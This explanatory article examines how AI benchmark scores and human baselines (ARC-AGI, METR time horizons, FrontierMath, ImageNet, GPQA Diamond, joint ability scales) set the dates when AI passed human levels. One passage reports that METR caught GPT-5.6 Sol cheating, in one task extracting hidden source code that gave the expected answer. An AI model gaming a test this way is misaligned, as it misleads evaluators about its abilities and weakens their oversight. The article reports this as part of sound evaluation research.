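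ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, and the foundation thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapter score seems better for dating when AI could first do the task at all, since people who play the games also remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. Comparisons between models should use the same harness for both. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced the figures in a widely repeated comparison between Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 99.9% came from the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness, so part of the apparent jump may come from the change of harness.

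Even the 99.9% doesn't show that Astra passed the best humans. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it. Under the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than that on 96% of levels. This result can be used to date when AI passed the typical successful player. To date when it passed the best players, someone would have to compare Astra's moves with theirs.

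Scoring rules can matter as much as harnesses. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The Decoder reports that Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and that METR considered none of these values reliable. If time horizons double every four months, that range represents about 18 months of progress. Whether Sol had passed the 40-hour level also depends on the scoring rule.

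### How corrections move old dates

A published score can change years after the test, and the crossing dates based on it change too. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks. Its figures for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the figure for GPT-5 rose by 55%. To see the effect, take tasks of 5 minutes and 3 hours as the lower and upper levels:

| | First model past 5 minutes | First model past 3 hours | Crossing time |
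|---|---|---|---|
| Old estimates | GPT-4, March 2023 (5.4 minutes) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (289 minutes) | 32 months |
| New estimates | A model later than the GPT-4 version of November 2023 (3.6 minutes) | GPT-5, August 2025 (214 minutes) | Less than 21 months |

The crossing time shrank by more than 11 months although none of the models had changed. METR believes the new tasks are an improvement but probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two rows don't measure exactly the same thing. Most of the new estimates also lie within the old confidence intervals, so the old crossing time of 32 months was less certain than it looked.

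METR's March 2026 correction was smaller. METR reads each time horizon off a fitted curve that shows success rates falling as tasks get longer. Until 3 March, the fitting procedure included a penalty that made the curves too shallow, which tended to raise the estimates for strong models and lower those for weak ones. Fixing this cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals about 1.3 months of progress.

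Other reasonable choices can have a larger effect near the ceiling. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, a difference of nearly three months of progress, mainly because the model did so well on a few AI research tasks. When METR counted the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, extending it towards lengths for which METR had no tasks.

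Tests can themselves contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June. It had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores rose for all models, but their ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

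Correcting a test can change crossing times even if the ranking of models stays the same. Suppose a third of the answers in the key are wrong, so that even a perfect solver gets only 67%. If AI's true score rises by 30 points a year, its recorded score rises by 20. If the human levels are 20% and 60% and come from another source, AI appears to take two years to get from one to the other, but it actually takes 16 months. If the human levels instead come from people who took the same faulty test, their scores are too low in the same proportion, and the crossing time is still correct. After a correction, researchers therefore need to rescore the people as well as the models.

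### What retesting can repair

Running old models on a corrected or new test can fill many of these gaps. It dates crossings that happened before the test existed and puts both ends of the range on the same scale. Epoch has done this for a selection of notable models on the corrected FrontierMath. If that selection omits the first model to pass the lower level, the recorded date for that level will still be too late and the measured crossing time too short.

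METR retested only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier series, partly because some had been withdrawn and partly because very old ones, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed substantial changes to the testing software. It therefore combined its old figures for the earliest models with new figures for the rest. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, while the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The unchanged long-run figure is weaker confirmation of the earlier estimate than it looks, because both use the same figures for the earliest models.

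Leaked questions mainly affect the scores of newer models. Answers published after a model's training data ended can't have been in that data, but they may be in a later model's. If leaks raise only the later model's score, the upper crossing looks too early and the crossing time too short. Epoch AI has a partial remedy for a newer benchmark of 68 problems, none of which had a known solution as of August 2026. It can drop any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. However, scores based on fewer problems are less precise. For a model that solves about half the problems, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 68 problems and nearly 9 with 34. The method also depends on knowing when each solution became available, which is difficult if it leaked privately.

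A model's test results can also improve after its release, as people find better ways to prompt or equip it. METR ran the same tasks through two sets of testing software and got 122 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one and 164 with the other. Much of that gap may be chance, since METR found statistically significant differences for only two of the five models it compared. If a technique invented in 2026 did lift a model from 2024 past a human level, a study of when the capability existed would date the crossing to 2024, while a study of when people could use it would keep the 2026 date, because nobody had the technique before then. If the 2024 model is no longer available, nobody can test it with the new technique, and its recorded failure shows only that it fell short with the methods of its day.

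## Human testing: how average and expert scores are set

Every crossing date depends on a human score, which researchers often get by testing a handful of people once. The winning AI scores in ImageNet, the photograph-labelling contest, are on record for nearly every year, so researchers can recompute AI Impacts' three-year crossing time for any choice of people and see how much that choice can matter.

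### ImageNet

The five untrained people whose scores set the lower level were researchers at AI Impacts and a few friends. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. They had no time limit, so each kept improving their guesses until they ran out of patience.

The upper level came from the contest's organisers. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky and colleagues reported on two annotators who practised before taking the test. The better one, whose score AI Impacts used, practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% of them wrong. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% of them wrong.

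The same paper gives the winning error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011, 16.4% in 2012, 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), adds 3.57% for 2015 and 2.25% for 2017. Accuracies of 74%, 81% and 89% are error rates of 26%, 19% and 11%, which gives these crossing times:

| Lower level | Up to the less practised annotator (12.0% error, passed in 2013) | Up to the better annotator (5.1% error, passed in 2015) |
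|---|---|---|
| Weakest volunteer (26% error, passed in 2011) | 2 years | 4 years |
| Median volunteer (19% error, passed in 2012) | 1 year | 3 years (the published figure) |
| Best volunteer (11% error, passed in 2014) | −1 year | 1 year |

The figure is negative because the best untrained volunteer made fewer errors than the less practised annotator, so AI passed the "trained" level first. Their error rates differed by only one percentage point, but because the contests were yearly, the measured gap is a full year. If AI's error rate had fallen evenly between contests, the two dates would be about two months apart.

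The right-hand column roughly shows the uncertainty from testing only five volunteers. If they were a random sample of untrained people, the true median would lie outside their range only if all five fell on the same side of it, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%. The crossing time up to the better annotator would therefore be between 1 and 4 years with 94% confidence. But AI Impacts says the volunteers were not a random sample, so the true figure could easily lie outside that range.

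The upper level depends heavily on practice. The annotators labelled about one photograph a minute, so the better one's 400 extra practice photographs would have taken about seven hours. Nearly half of the less practised annotator's errors came from not spotting the right category in the list of 1,000, compared with about a quarter of the better annotator's. On the 204 photographs they both labelled, the less practised annotator made 24 errors and the better one made 11, so the gap isn't explained by one of them getting easier photographs. Talent may explain part of it, but the seven extra hours of practice could account for much of the difference between an upper crossing in 2013 and one in 2015.

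Russakovsky and colleagues also combined the two annotators, counting a photograph as correct if either got it right. This lowered the error rate to 2.4%, which the 2017 winner reached but the 2015 winner did not. If 2.4% is taken as the top of the human range, programs took up to five years to get there from the median volunteer's level. The comparison favors the humans, because the pair had ten guesses at each photograph and the programs had five.

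Even within 2015, the date of the crossing is uncertain. In February, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% and described it as the first published result to surpass humans on this task. That was only 0.16 points below the better annotator's 5.1%, which has a standard error of 0.57 points because it rests on 1,500 photographs. The 3.57% error rate that won that year's contest is a much safer basis for the date. The February paper also warned that its result didn't show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

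Another experiment moves the upper crossing about five years later. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested five people who had trained for two months. The researchers allowed one guess per photograph but accepted any label that correctly described something in it. The five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, 3 to 9 points better than the models of early 2015. Only models from 2020 were on a par with the best person, and a direct test still favoured the person (p = 0.037).

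The 2012 and 2020 results use different scoring rules, and nobody has tested untrained volunteers under the new one, so the eight years between them are not a reliable crossing time. The five trained people also labelled a second set of photographs, which other researchers had collected in the same way as the first. Their scores barely changed, but the best model's score fell from 95.5% to 89.6%, so on those photographs AI in 2020 still scored below all five.

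### GPQA Diamond

GPQA is a test of graduate-level science with questions written to be hard to answer with a web search. Its Diamond subset has 198 questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25% on average. At least two expert baselines for it are in use. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which collects human scores to place people and AI on a common scale, lists both 81.2% and 69.7% for experts. It lists 21.9% for skilled people from other fields, which is worse than guessing.

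Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives a third pair of figures for Diamond, 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, but these probably belong to the larger set of questions. The benchmark directory LabIndex quotes the same two numbers as the general human baseline and gives a separate expert figure of 81.3% for Diamond.

The non-experts' score is below chance because of how the questions were chosen. Vals AI, a company that tests models, explains that a question qualified for Diamond if the expert validators answered it correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. If those same answers are used as the human baseline, most of the non-experts' lucky guesses are missing from it, because any question that two or more of them guessed correctly was excluded.

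The size of this effect is easy to calculate if all questions are equally hard. Let p be the probability that a non-expert answers a question correctly. A question stays in the set if none of the three is right, with probability (1 − p)³, or exactly one is, with probability 3p(1 − p)². The average non-expert score on the questions that stay is then:

score = p / (1 + 2p)

People who guess at random have a 25% chance of getting each question right, but they would score 16.7% on the selected questions. People who score 34% on the full set would score 20.2% on the selected questions, close to the published 21.9%, so selection alone could produce the whole drop. However, some questions are harder than others, and the filter keeps more of the hard ones, so a new group of non-experts would probably score between 21.9% and 34%.

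For experts, the bias runs the other way. If the rule were applied strictly, they would score 100% on Diamond whatever they knew, because every question they missed would be removed. They scored 81.2%, so the rule had exceptions. These exceptions may have covered wrong answers that experts later recognised as clear mistakes, since LabIndex reports that discounting such mistakes raises expert accuracy from 65% to 74%.

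The best check is to test new people on the selected questions. OpenAI did this with its own recruited experts with PhDs, who scored 69.7%, 11.5 points below the original expert score. If they were as able as the original experts, choosing clearer questions raised true expert accuracy by about 5 points, from 65% to 69.7%, and the other 11.5 points came from selection. This split is only a guess, because the two groups may also have differed in ability, time or motivation. The 69.7% is still the better estimate of how a new expert would do.

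The AI scores date the crossing of the 69.7% expert baseline fairly well. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), published on 12 September, reports scores of 50.6% for GPT-4o, 73.3% for o1-preview and 77.3% for o1, and describes o1 as the first model to surpass its experts. The public could use o1-preview the same day, so the date also holds for public access. A 65% baseline would give the same date on these figures, because GPT-4o scored well below both levels.

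The same scores show only that models passed 81.2% after 12 September 2024. If o3 was the first to do so, the crossing came three months after that date, based on its demonstration, or seven months after, based on its delayed release. By June 2026, the top models were scoring 93% to 94%, according to LabIndex.

A single expert score can also hide differences between subjects. On the Diamond questions, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. If physicists and chemists both scored near the experts' average of 69.7%, then by September 2024 AI had passed the physicists by a wide margin but had not yet passed the chemists.

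GPQA Diamond cannot give a crossing time from non-expert to expert. Random guessing beats the non-expert score of 21.9% on average, so that score doesn't mark any level of skill. The non-expert score of 34% is above chance but comes from a different set of questions.

### Other thin baselines

Many widely used tests have human scores from even fewer people. These are some of the figures that General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected:

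| Test | Label for the group | Score | Who set the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | Skilled generalist | 40% | One doctoral student in computer science |
| MATH, hardest level | Top performer | 90% | One winner of three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | Average human | 34.5% | Online crowd workers |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | Domain expert | 89.8% | The test's authors, by estimate |
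| SimpleBench, common-sense puzzles | Average human | 83.7% | Nine people |

Only one person at each skill level took the MATH test, so the data don't show how much scores vary among doctoral students or among medallists. In September 2024, OpenAI reported MATH scores of 60.3% for GPT-4o, 85.5% for o1-preview and 94.8% for o1. The full o1 beat the medallist's 90%, but of the two o1 models, only o1-preview was public, and it scored below the medallist. If the medallist had scored 85%, a public model would have beaten that score the same day. The comparison is loose because OpenAI doesn't say that its scores are for MATH's hardest level.

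The expert score on MMLU is an estimate, and a small error in it could change which model was the first to reach expert level. GPT-4o scored 88.0%, and both versions of o1 scored above 90%. If the estimate is two points too high, GPT-4o or an earlier model reached expert level before o1.

METR's human baselines are completion times rather than scores. It has measured these times for few of its long tasks and relies on estimates for the others. If its estimates for tasks around the 40-hour level were twice the true times, a model that appeared to have a 40-hour horizon would really have a 20-hour one. With horizons doubling every four months, AI would appear to reach the 40-hour level four months too early. If METR measured the times of the short tasks directly, the date for the lower level would not have the same error, so the two would not cancel.

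### Separating the errors

Testing few people and using few questions are different problems, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. If a group's true score is 70%, a random sample of 198 questions gives a standard error of:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 198) ≈ 3.3 percentage points

Because the test has only 198 questions, the experts' score may differ from the one they would get on all questions of that kind. Testing a thousand more experts would not reduce this error, because they would all answer the same questions. When AI and people answer the same questions, part of the error cancels in the comparison, since an unusually easy set raises both scores. The AI score has an error too, and Epoch AI puts the standard error in its own GPQA runs at about 2 to 3 points.

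The error from testing only a few people depends on how much their scores vary. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their average is 7.1 points with two experts and 2 points with 25. The five trained people in the ImageNet experiment by Shankar and colleagues had a standard deviation of only 2.1 points, while the scores of AI Impacts' untrained volunteers ranged over 15 points. Measuring the average human score may therefore require more people than measuring the expert score, though it often gets less attention.

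A larger sample doesn't help if researchers recruit the wrong people, and they don't agree on who the right people are. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) treats the whole world population as the ideal reference, but warns that this population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, which makes "human level" easier for AI to meet. On most tests, using the whole population would lower the average human score, so AI would reach it earlier. If the expert score stayed the same, the measured time from average to expert would then be longer.

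Time, tools and pay can affect human scores as much as ability does. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, teams totalling about 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts together solved 35% of the problems in four and a half hours with internet access. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab notes that such problems often take experts hours each, so the 35% probably understates what the same people could do in a month.

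*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing experiments, controls these conditions more closely. Its 24 experts had the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The researchers also paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting.

A baseline also depends on whether researchers report an average, a team score or the best attempt. On ARC-AGI-1, an early set of visual puzzles, the average crowd worker scored 77%, but a panel scored 98% when a puzzle counted as solved if at least two people solved it. Similarly, the AI model o1-preview scored 73.3% on GPQA Diamond with one answer per question and 78.3% by majority vote over 64 answers. Comparing the majority-vote score with an individual expert's score, or the single-answer score with a panel's, would shift the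 crossing date.

Another problem with best-attempt baselines is that they rise with the number of people tested. *TasteVal* uses the best attempt from at least two experts per task. If scores are normally distributed, the best score from two people is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best from five is 1.16 above. With a standard deviation of 10 points, testing five experts instead of two would raise the baseline by 6 points on average, even if the experts were no more skilled.

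### Turning a score error into a date error

The rule given earlier for converting points into time works if AI's score rises roughly along a straight line near the crossing:

date error ≈ score error / AI's rate of improvement

The two expert baselines for GPQA Diamond are 11.5 points apart. If AI improves by 2 points a month, it should cross them nearly 6 months apart (11.5 / 2). At the same rate, the 3.3-point standard error from question sampling is equivalent to 1.6 months.

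For a crossing time, the errors at the two ends combine. Suppose the lower baseline has a standard error of 5 points at a time when AI gains 4 points a month, and the upper one has a standard error of 3.3 points when AI gains 2. The date errors are 1.25 and 1.65 months. If they are independent, the crossing time has a standard error of:

√(1.25² + 1.65²) ≈ 2.1 months

This is 6% of a three-year crossing and 17% of a one-year crossing. The lower baseline contributes less here despite its larger score error, because AI was improving faster when it passed that level.

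Converting an error in the human baseline from points to months becomes unreliable near the top of a test, where scores flatten out. The winning ImageNet error rate fell by 9.4 points between 2011 and 2012, but by only 1.3 points between 2015 and 2017. A baseline error of one point therefore corresponds to about 1.3 months at the earlier rate and 18 months at the later one. GPQA has reached the same stage, and Epoch AI calls it "clearly saturated". LabIndex reports an estimate that about 8% of GPQA's questions may be invalid, so a small difference between two scores above 90% may have little to do with scientific skill. If the human baseline is above the highest score a test allows, AI will never cross it on that test, and dividing by the rate of improvement gives a meaningless date.

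The conversion also fails when AI improves in a jump. OpenAI's published scores on GPQA Diamond rose from 50.6% for GPT-4o to 73.3% for o1-preview, so any expert baseline between 51% and 73% has the same crossing date. At 2 points a month, the crossing dates for baselines of 65% and 69.7% should be more than two months apart, but they are the same. But baselines of 73% and 74% would have different dates for public access, because o1-preview passed only the 73% baseline.

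It is therefore safer to look up the first model to exceed each plausible baseline, as in the ImageNet table, and to use the formula only where scores are frequent and rise steadily.

### What better baselines would cost

Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in a paper at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. According to General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, the review found that the baselines were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. Wei and colleagues proposed a checklist for designing and documenting baselines. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite the review for a more specific problem, that developers may say a model scores "above human average" without defining the level of expertise they mean.

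Better documentation would take little work, because anyone who has run a human baseline already knows the details to report. STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological skills, covers whom developers tested, how they recruited them, how they got people to perform well and how the human test differed from the AI one. With the number of people tested and the spread of their scores, an analyst could calculate an error for the crossing date instead of guessing it. But basic statistics are often missing even for AI scores. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks and found that most did not report the statistical significance of their results.

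Testing more people under better conditions takes a lot of time. In the experiment by Shankar and colleagues, labelling 2,000 photographs took the median participant 36 hours, after two months of training and the writing of a long guide to the categories. All five participants were co-authors, because the researchers found it hard to get anyone else to spend that much time. For TasteVal, the preparatory reading alone took between 96 and 384 paid hours.

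Setting a new expert baseline for GPQA Diamond by testing 25 people on all 198 questions, at half an hour per question, would take 2,475 hours and cost about $250,000 at $100 an hour. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the error from differences between people would fall from 10 points with one expert to 2 points with 25. If AI scores rise by 2 points a month, the error in the date when AI crosses the expert baseline would fall from five months to one.

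A cheaper design would get most of the benefit. If each of the 25 experts answered a random 40 questions, the work would take 500 hours and cost about $50,000. The smaller set of questions would add a standard error of about 7 points to each person's score, but the error of the group average would rise only from 2.0 points to 2.5. The experts would need to have had no part in choosing the questions, or the new baseline would have the same bias as the 81.2%.

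## Joint statistical models of human and AI scores

Most benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, cannot measure both ends of the human range, so they cannot give a crossing time on their own. Joint statistical models avoid this problem by pooling results from many benchmarks. They estimate every test-taker's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, so analysts can compare crowd workers with an AI model that never took the same test.

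### The Rosetta Stone method

Researchers at Epoch AI and the AI company Google DeepMind developed one such method. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of it was empty. They assumed that every score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

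C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, the difficulty is the ability at which a benchmark is most sensitive, and the slope determines how wide a range of abilities it can measure.

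The slope also affects how far an error in a human baseline misplaces the group on the scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a running version of the method. The index gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult on this index, but going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. An error of 5 percentage points in a human baseline near 50% therefore misplaces the group by about 2.5 index points on WeirdML and 1 on ARC-AGI.

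The method compares models through chains of shared tests. Suppose all slopes are 1, and model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark while model B scores 88%. Since σ(2) is 88%, B is 2 units above A. B scores 27% on a hard benchmark, and σ(−1) is 27%, so that benchmark's difficulty is 1 unit above B's ability. Model C took only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, which puts it 3 units above A, although A and C have no test in common.

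In practice the slopes are also unknown, and the scores never agree perfectly. A computer starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Many solutions fit equally well, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every ability and difficulty, or stretch the whole scale and shrink the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues chose one solution by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

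The statistical model is fitted without dates. Ho and colleagues then plotted the estimated abilities against release dates and found that the best AI models had improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That interval therefore does not account for release lags, and neither does the interval for any crossing date read from such a plot.

### Adding people to the scale

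In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people by treating each human group as if it were an AI model. It sorted published human scores into groups, gave each group a row in the table of scores and refitted the statistical model. The average-human group, for example, scored 34.5% on MMLU and 88.4% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The lab left out eight benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and WinoGrande, that are easy for people but were hard for AI.

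To date the crossings, the lab fitted a straight line to the abilities of the three best AI models at each release date and found where it met each human level. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab reports these results:

| Human group | Who belongs to it | Level | Date the line reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | Educated people from other fields | 1.54 | February 2024 |
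| Domain expert | Specialists, mostly with PhDs | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | Expert teams or majority votes | 2.97 | No date given |
| Top performer | The best individuals | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

AI took 29 months, based on these dates, to go from average human to domain expert, and it should take 58 months to go from average human to top performer.

A smooth line can pass a level long after the first model did. In Ho and colleagues' fit, the GPT-4 of March 2023 has an ability of 1.60. If its ability is about the same in the lab's version, GPT-4 passed the skilled generalists 11 months before the line did. The time from average human to skilled generalist would then be 3 months instead of 14, assuming the date for the average human stays the same.

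The human levels also rest on less data than Ho and colleagues required for AI models. They dropped every AI model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Of the human groups in the lab's table, only skilled generalists have scores on four benchmarks, and one of those scores, 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, is below chance.

### The uncertainty missing from the forecast

The lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the top-performer crossing. It says that this interval does not account for uncertainty in the top-performer level itself. The size of the omission follows from the pace of the line:

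(4.53 − 0.55) / 58 months ≈ 0.069 units a month

The published interval extends 5 months either side of October 2027. The line rises by about 0.34 units in 5 months, so if the lab has misplaced top performers by 0.34 units, the crossing date moves by as much as the interval's half-width.

If the level has its own 95% interval of ±0.34 units, or about 5 months of progress, and its error is independent of the error in the line, the half-width becomes √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 months. If the level is uncertain by ±1 unit, or 14.5 months, the half-width becomes √(5² + 14.5²) ≈ 15 months, and the interval runs from July 2026 to January 2029.

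A small change in a human score can move a level by 0.34 units. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a change from 90% to either 95% or 82% is enough. At the same slope, the two expert baselines for GPQA Diamond, 81.2% and 69.7%, are 0.31 units apart. Two groups of experts who took the same test can therefore differ by nearly enough to double the date's variance.

The top-performer level comes from two scores, both 90%. One is from the mathematics medallist who took MATH, and the other is from the best player on GeoBench, a test of recognising where a picture was taken. OpenAI's o1 had already beaten the medallist's score by September 2024, so that score can't explain why top performers are so far ahead of AI. Most of that lead probably comes from the GeoBench player. If so, the forecast for top performers in "technical and scientific" skills depends heavily on one person's GeoBench score.

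The MATH score may also make the level slightly too high. According to a note in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's table of human scores, the medallist's 90% is for problems of every difficulty, while the AI scores are for the hardest problems only. The medallist would probably have scored lower on those alone.

The pace is another source of error. The lab's line rises by about 0.82 units a year, about 50% faster than the 0.55 found by Ho and colleagues. If the units are of similar size in both fits, AI would take 43 months at the slower pace to get from domain expert to top performer, which would delay the crossing from October 2027 to December 2028. Ho and colleagues also found a faster pace of 0.69 units a year since April 2024, which would put the crossing in April 2028. Both dates are outside the published interval. Part of the difference in pace may come from the choice of benchmarks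 and leading models, but the interval doesn't show how much these choices matter.

The forecast also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this curve, rather than anything observed about AI, determines the size of a unit of ability. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, the line fitted the scores about as well. Stretching the scale does not change whether a model is above or below a human group, because that depends only on their order. But a forecast also requires the distance between them. Top performers are 1.72 units above GPT-5, the strongest model in the lab's data, and no AI score shows how long AI will take to cross that distance.

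### Why one scale fails

When the lab restored the eight benchmarks that are easy for people, average humans came out above both skilled generalists and domain experts. Crowd workers had mostly taken common-sense tests. Because AI models did badly on these tests, the method treated the tests as difficult and assigned a high ability to anyone who did well on them. Skilled generalists had mostly taken hard scientific tests such as GPQA Diamond, and scored poorly.

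Experts would presumably do well on the common-sense tests too, but the table had few such scores for them. To fill the gap, the lab assigned skilled generalists and experts a score of 100% wherever average humans had scored above 90%. Most expert groups then ranked above average humans again, but the estimated level for average humans was still too high. The lab thinks this is because average people have no scores on the hard benchmarks.

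Some of the misfit remains even without the eight benchmarks. The lab used ScienceQA to set its scale, apparently at a difficulty of 0.776. An average human with an ability of 0.55 should then score below 50% on that test, but the crowd workers scored 88.4%. Their 34.5% on MMLU implies a much lower ability than their ScienceQA score does, so 0.55 is a compromise between the two. The December 2022 crossing date depends on that estimate.

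### Four skills instead of one

At the end of August 2026 the lab completed a new version that gives each test-taker four abilities, s₁ to s₄. The expected score on a benchmark is:

score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₃s₃ + a₄s₄ − d)

Here c is the score from guessing and d is the difficulty. The weights a₁ to a₄ are how much each skill counts on that benchmark. A strong skill can make up for a weak one, because the formula adds them. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but fitting it did not produce a stable solution.

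The new version is Bayesian. The computer draws thousands of sets of ability values that are plausible given the scores, instead of finding one best value for each ability. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain the estimates are.

Only 6% of the new table's cells had scores, an average of about six per test-taker, and repeated runs of the fit reached different solutions. The lab therefore added two assumptions. It required domain experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, and committees to be at least as good as their members. It also assumed, less strictly, that each new release in a family of AI models tends to improve on the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four skills, and the fit predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did.

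To forecast crossings, the lab extended the record on each skill at its pace over the previous 18 months. These are the central results from the six runs that agreed on where the human groups belong:

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Best AI around 1 September 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI | Probably past average humans, about level with skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
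| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on hazardous biology and chemistry | Past every human group, with probabilities of 85% to 95% | None needed |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as freelance projects and software repair | Reaching skilled generalists | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and general knowledge | Unknown, because frontier models have not taken the tests that best define this skill | None |

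The uncertainty is large. At 95%, the intervals extend several years beyond these dates, and further still for agentic capabilities.

The scientific knowledge result conflicts with the lab's own March analysis. In the March analysis, AI passed domain experts in May 2025 and still had more than a year to go before it reached top performers. In the new version, every AI model since 2023 is above every human group. Yet in 2024 GPT-4o was still well below both expert baselines for GPQA Diamond. A likely reason for the discrepancy is that the scientific skill also includes a chemistry test on which PhD chemists scored 43.3% and the best AI model scored 80.9%. The lab thinks these tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do science. If AI had passed every group by 2023, the data start too late to show how long the crossing took.

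The groups also changed between the two analyses. The medallist who had been a top performer in March was now classed as a domain expert, and the 89.8% on MMLU, formerly the domain-expert score, was now assigned to top high-school students. A crossing date can therefore differ between the analyses because a person was moved to a different group, even if nobody took a new test.

On average, the other four runs placed the human groups 2.71 units lower on agentic capabilities and 0.71 units higher on fluid intelligence. In these runs, AI will soon have passed every human group on agentic capabilities, but it is still below average humans on fluid intelligence. The forecast dates move by a few months to years.

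The two solutions fit the scores equally well. The number of runs that reach each solution can depend on where the runs start, so the six-to-four split doesn't mean that the first has a 60% chance of being right. The lab's main intervals use only the six runs, so they leave out the disagreement with the other four. An interval that covered both solutions would be wider, and for fluid intelligence it would include the possibility that even the lower crossing has not happened yet.

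### What pooling adds, and which tests are missing

Pooling results across tests makes a crossing date less dependent on one lucky result or badly chosen test. If a model does unusually well on GPQA Diamond, its weaker results elsewhere lower its estimated ability. A joint model can also estimate the ability of an AI system that skipped a test, which helps when nobody ran the first model to cross a level. The Bayesian version also gives an interval for every ability. Some of its intervals are too wide, because actual scores fall near the middle of the predicted range more often than they should.

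No statistical method can replace a missing human test, however. The lab's list has no human score for any of the three benchmarks that best define agentic capabilities. For the three that best define fluid intelligence, it has scores from average people and science graduates, but none from domain experts or top performers. The positions of those two groups come from other tests and from the imposed ordering. The ordering requires experts to be at least as good as generalists, but it doesn't set the size of the gap between them, and the forecast of spring 2027 depends on that gap.

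The gap in legacy question answering would be easier to close. The eight benchmarks that best define this skill were last used on models from mid-2024 or earlier, and human groups appear to be ahead of those models. Running the benchmarks on current models would show whether human groups are still ahead, without the need to recruit more participants.

Some of the data also count more than once. Ho and colleagues warn that splitting one benchmark into two doubles the weight of its questions. The lab's newer table lists both GPQA Diamond and separate entries for its biology and chemistry questions, so the same answers can be counted twice in an ability estimate and make it look more certain than it is.

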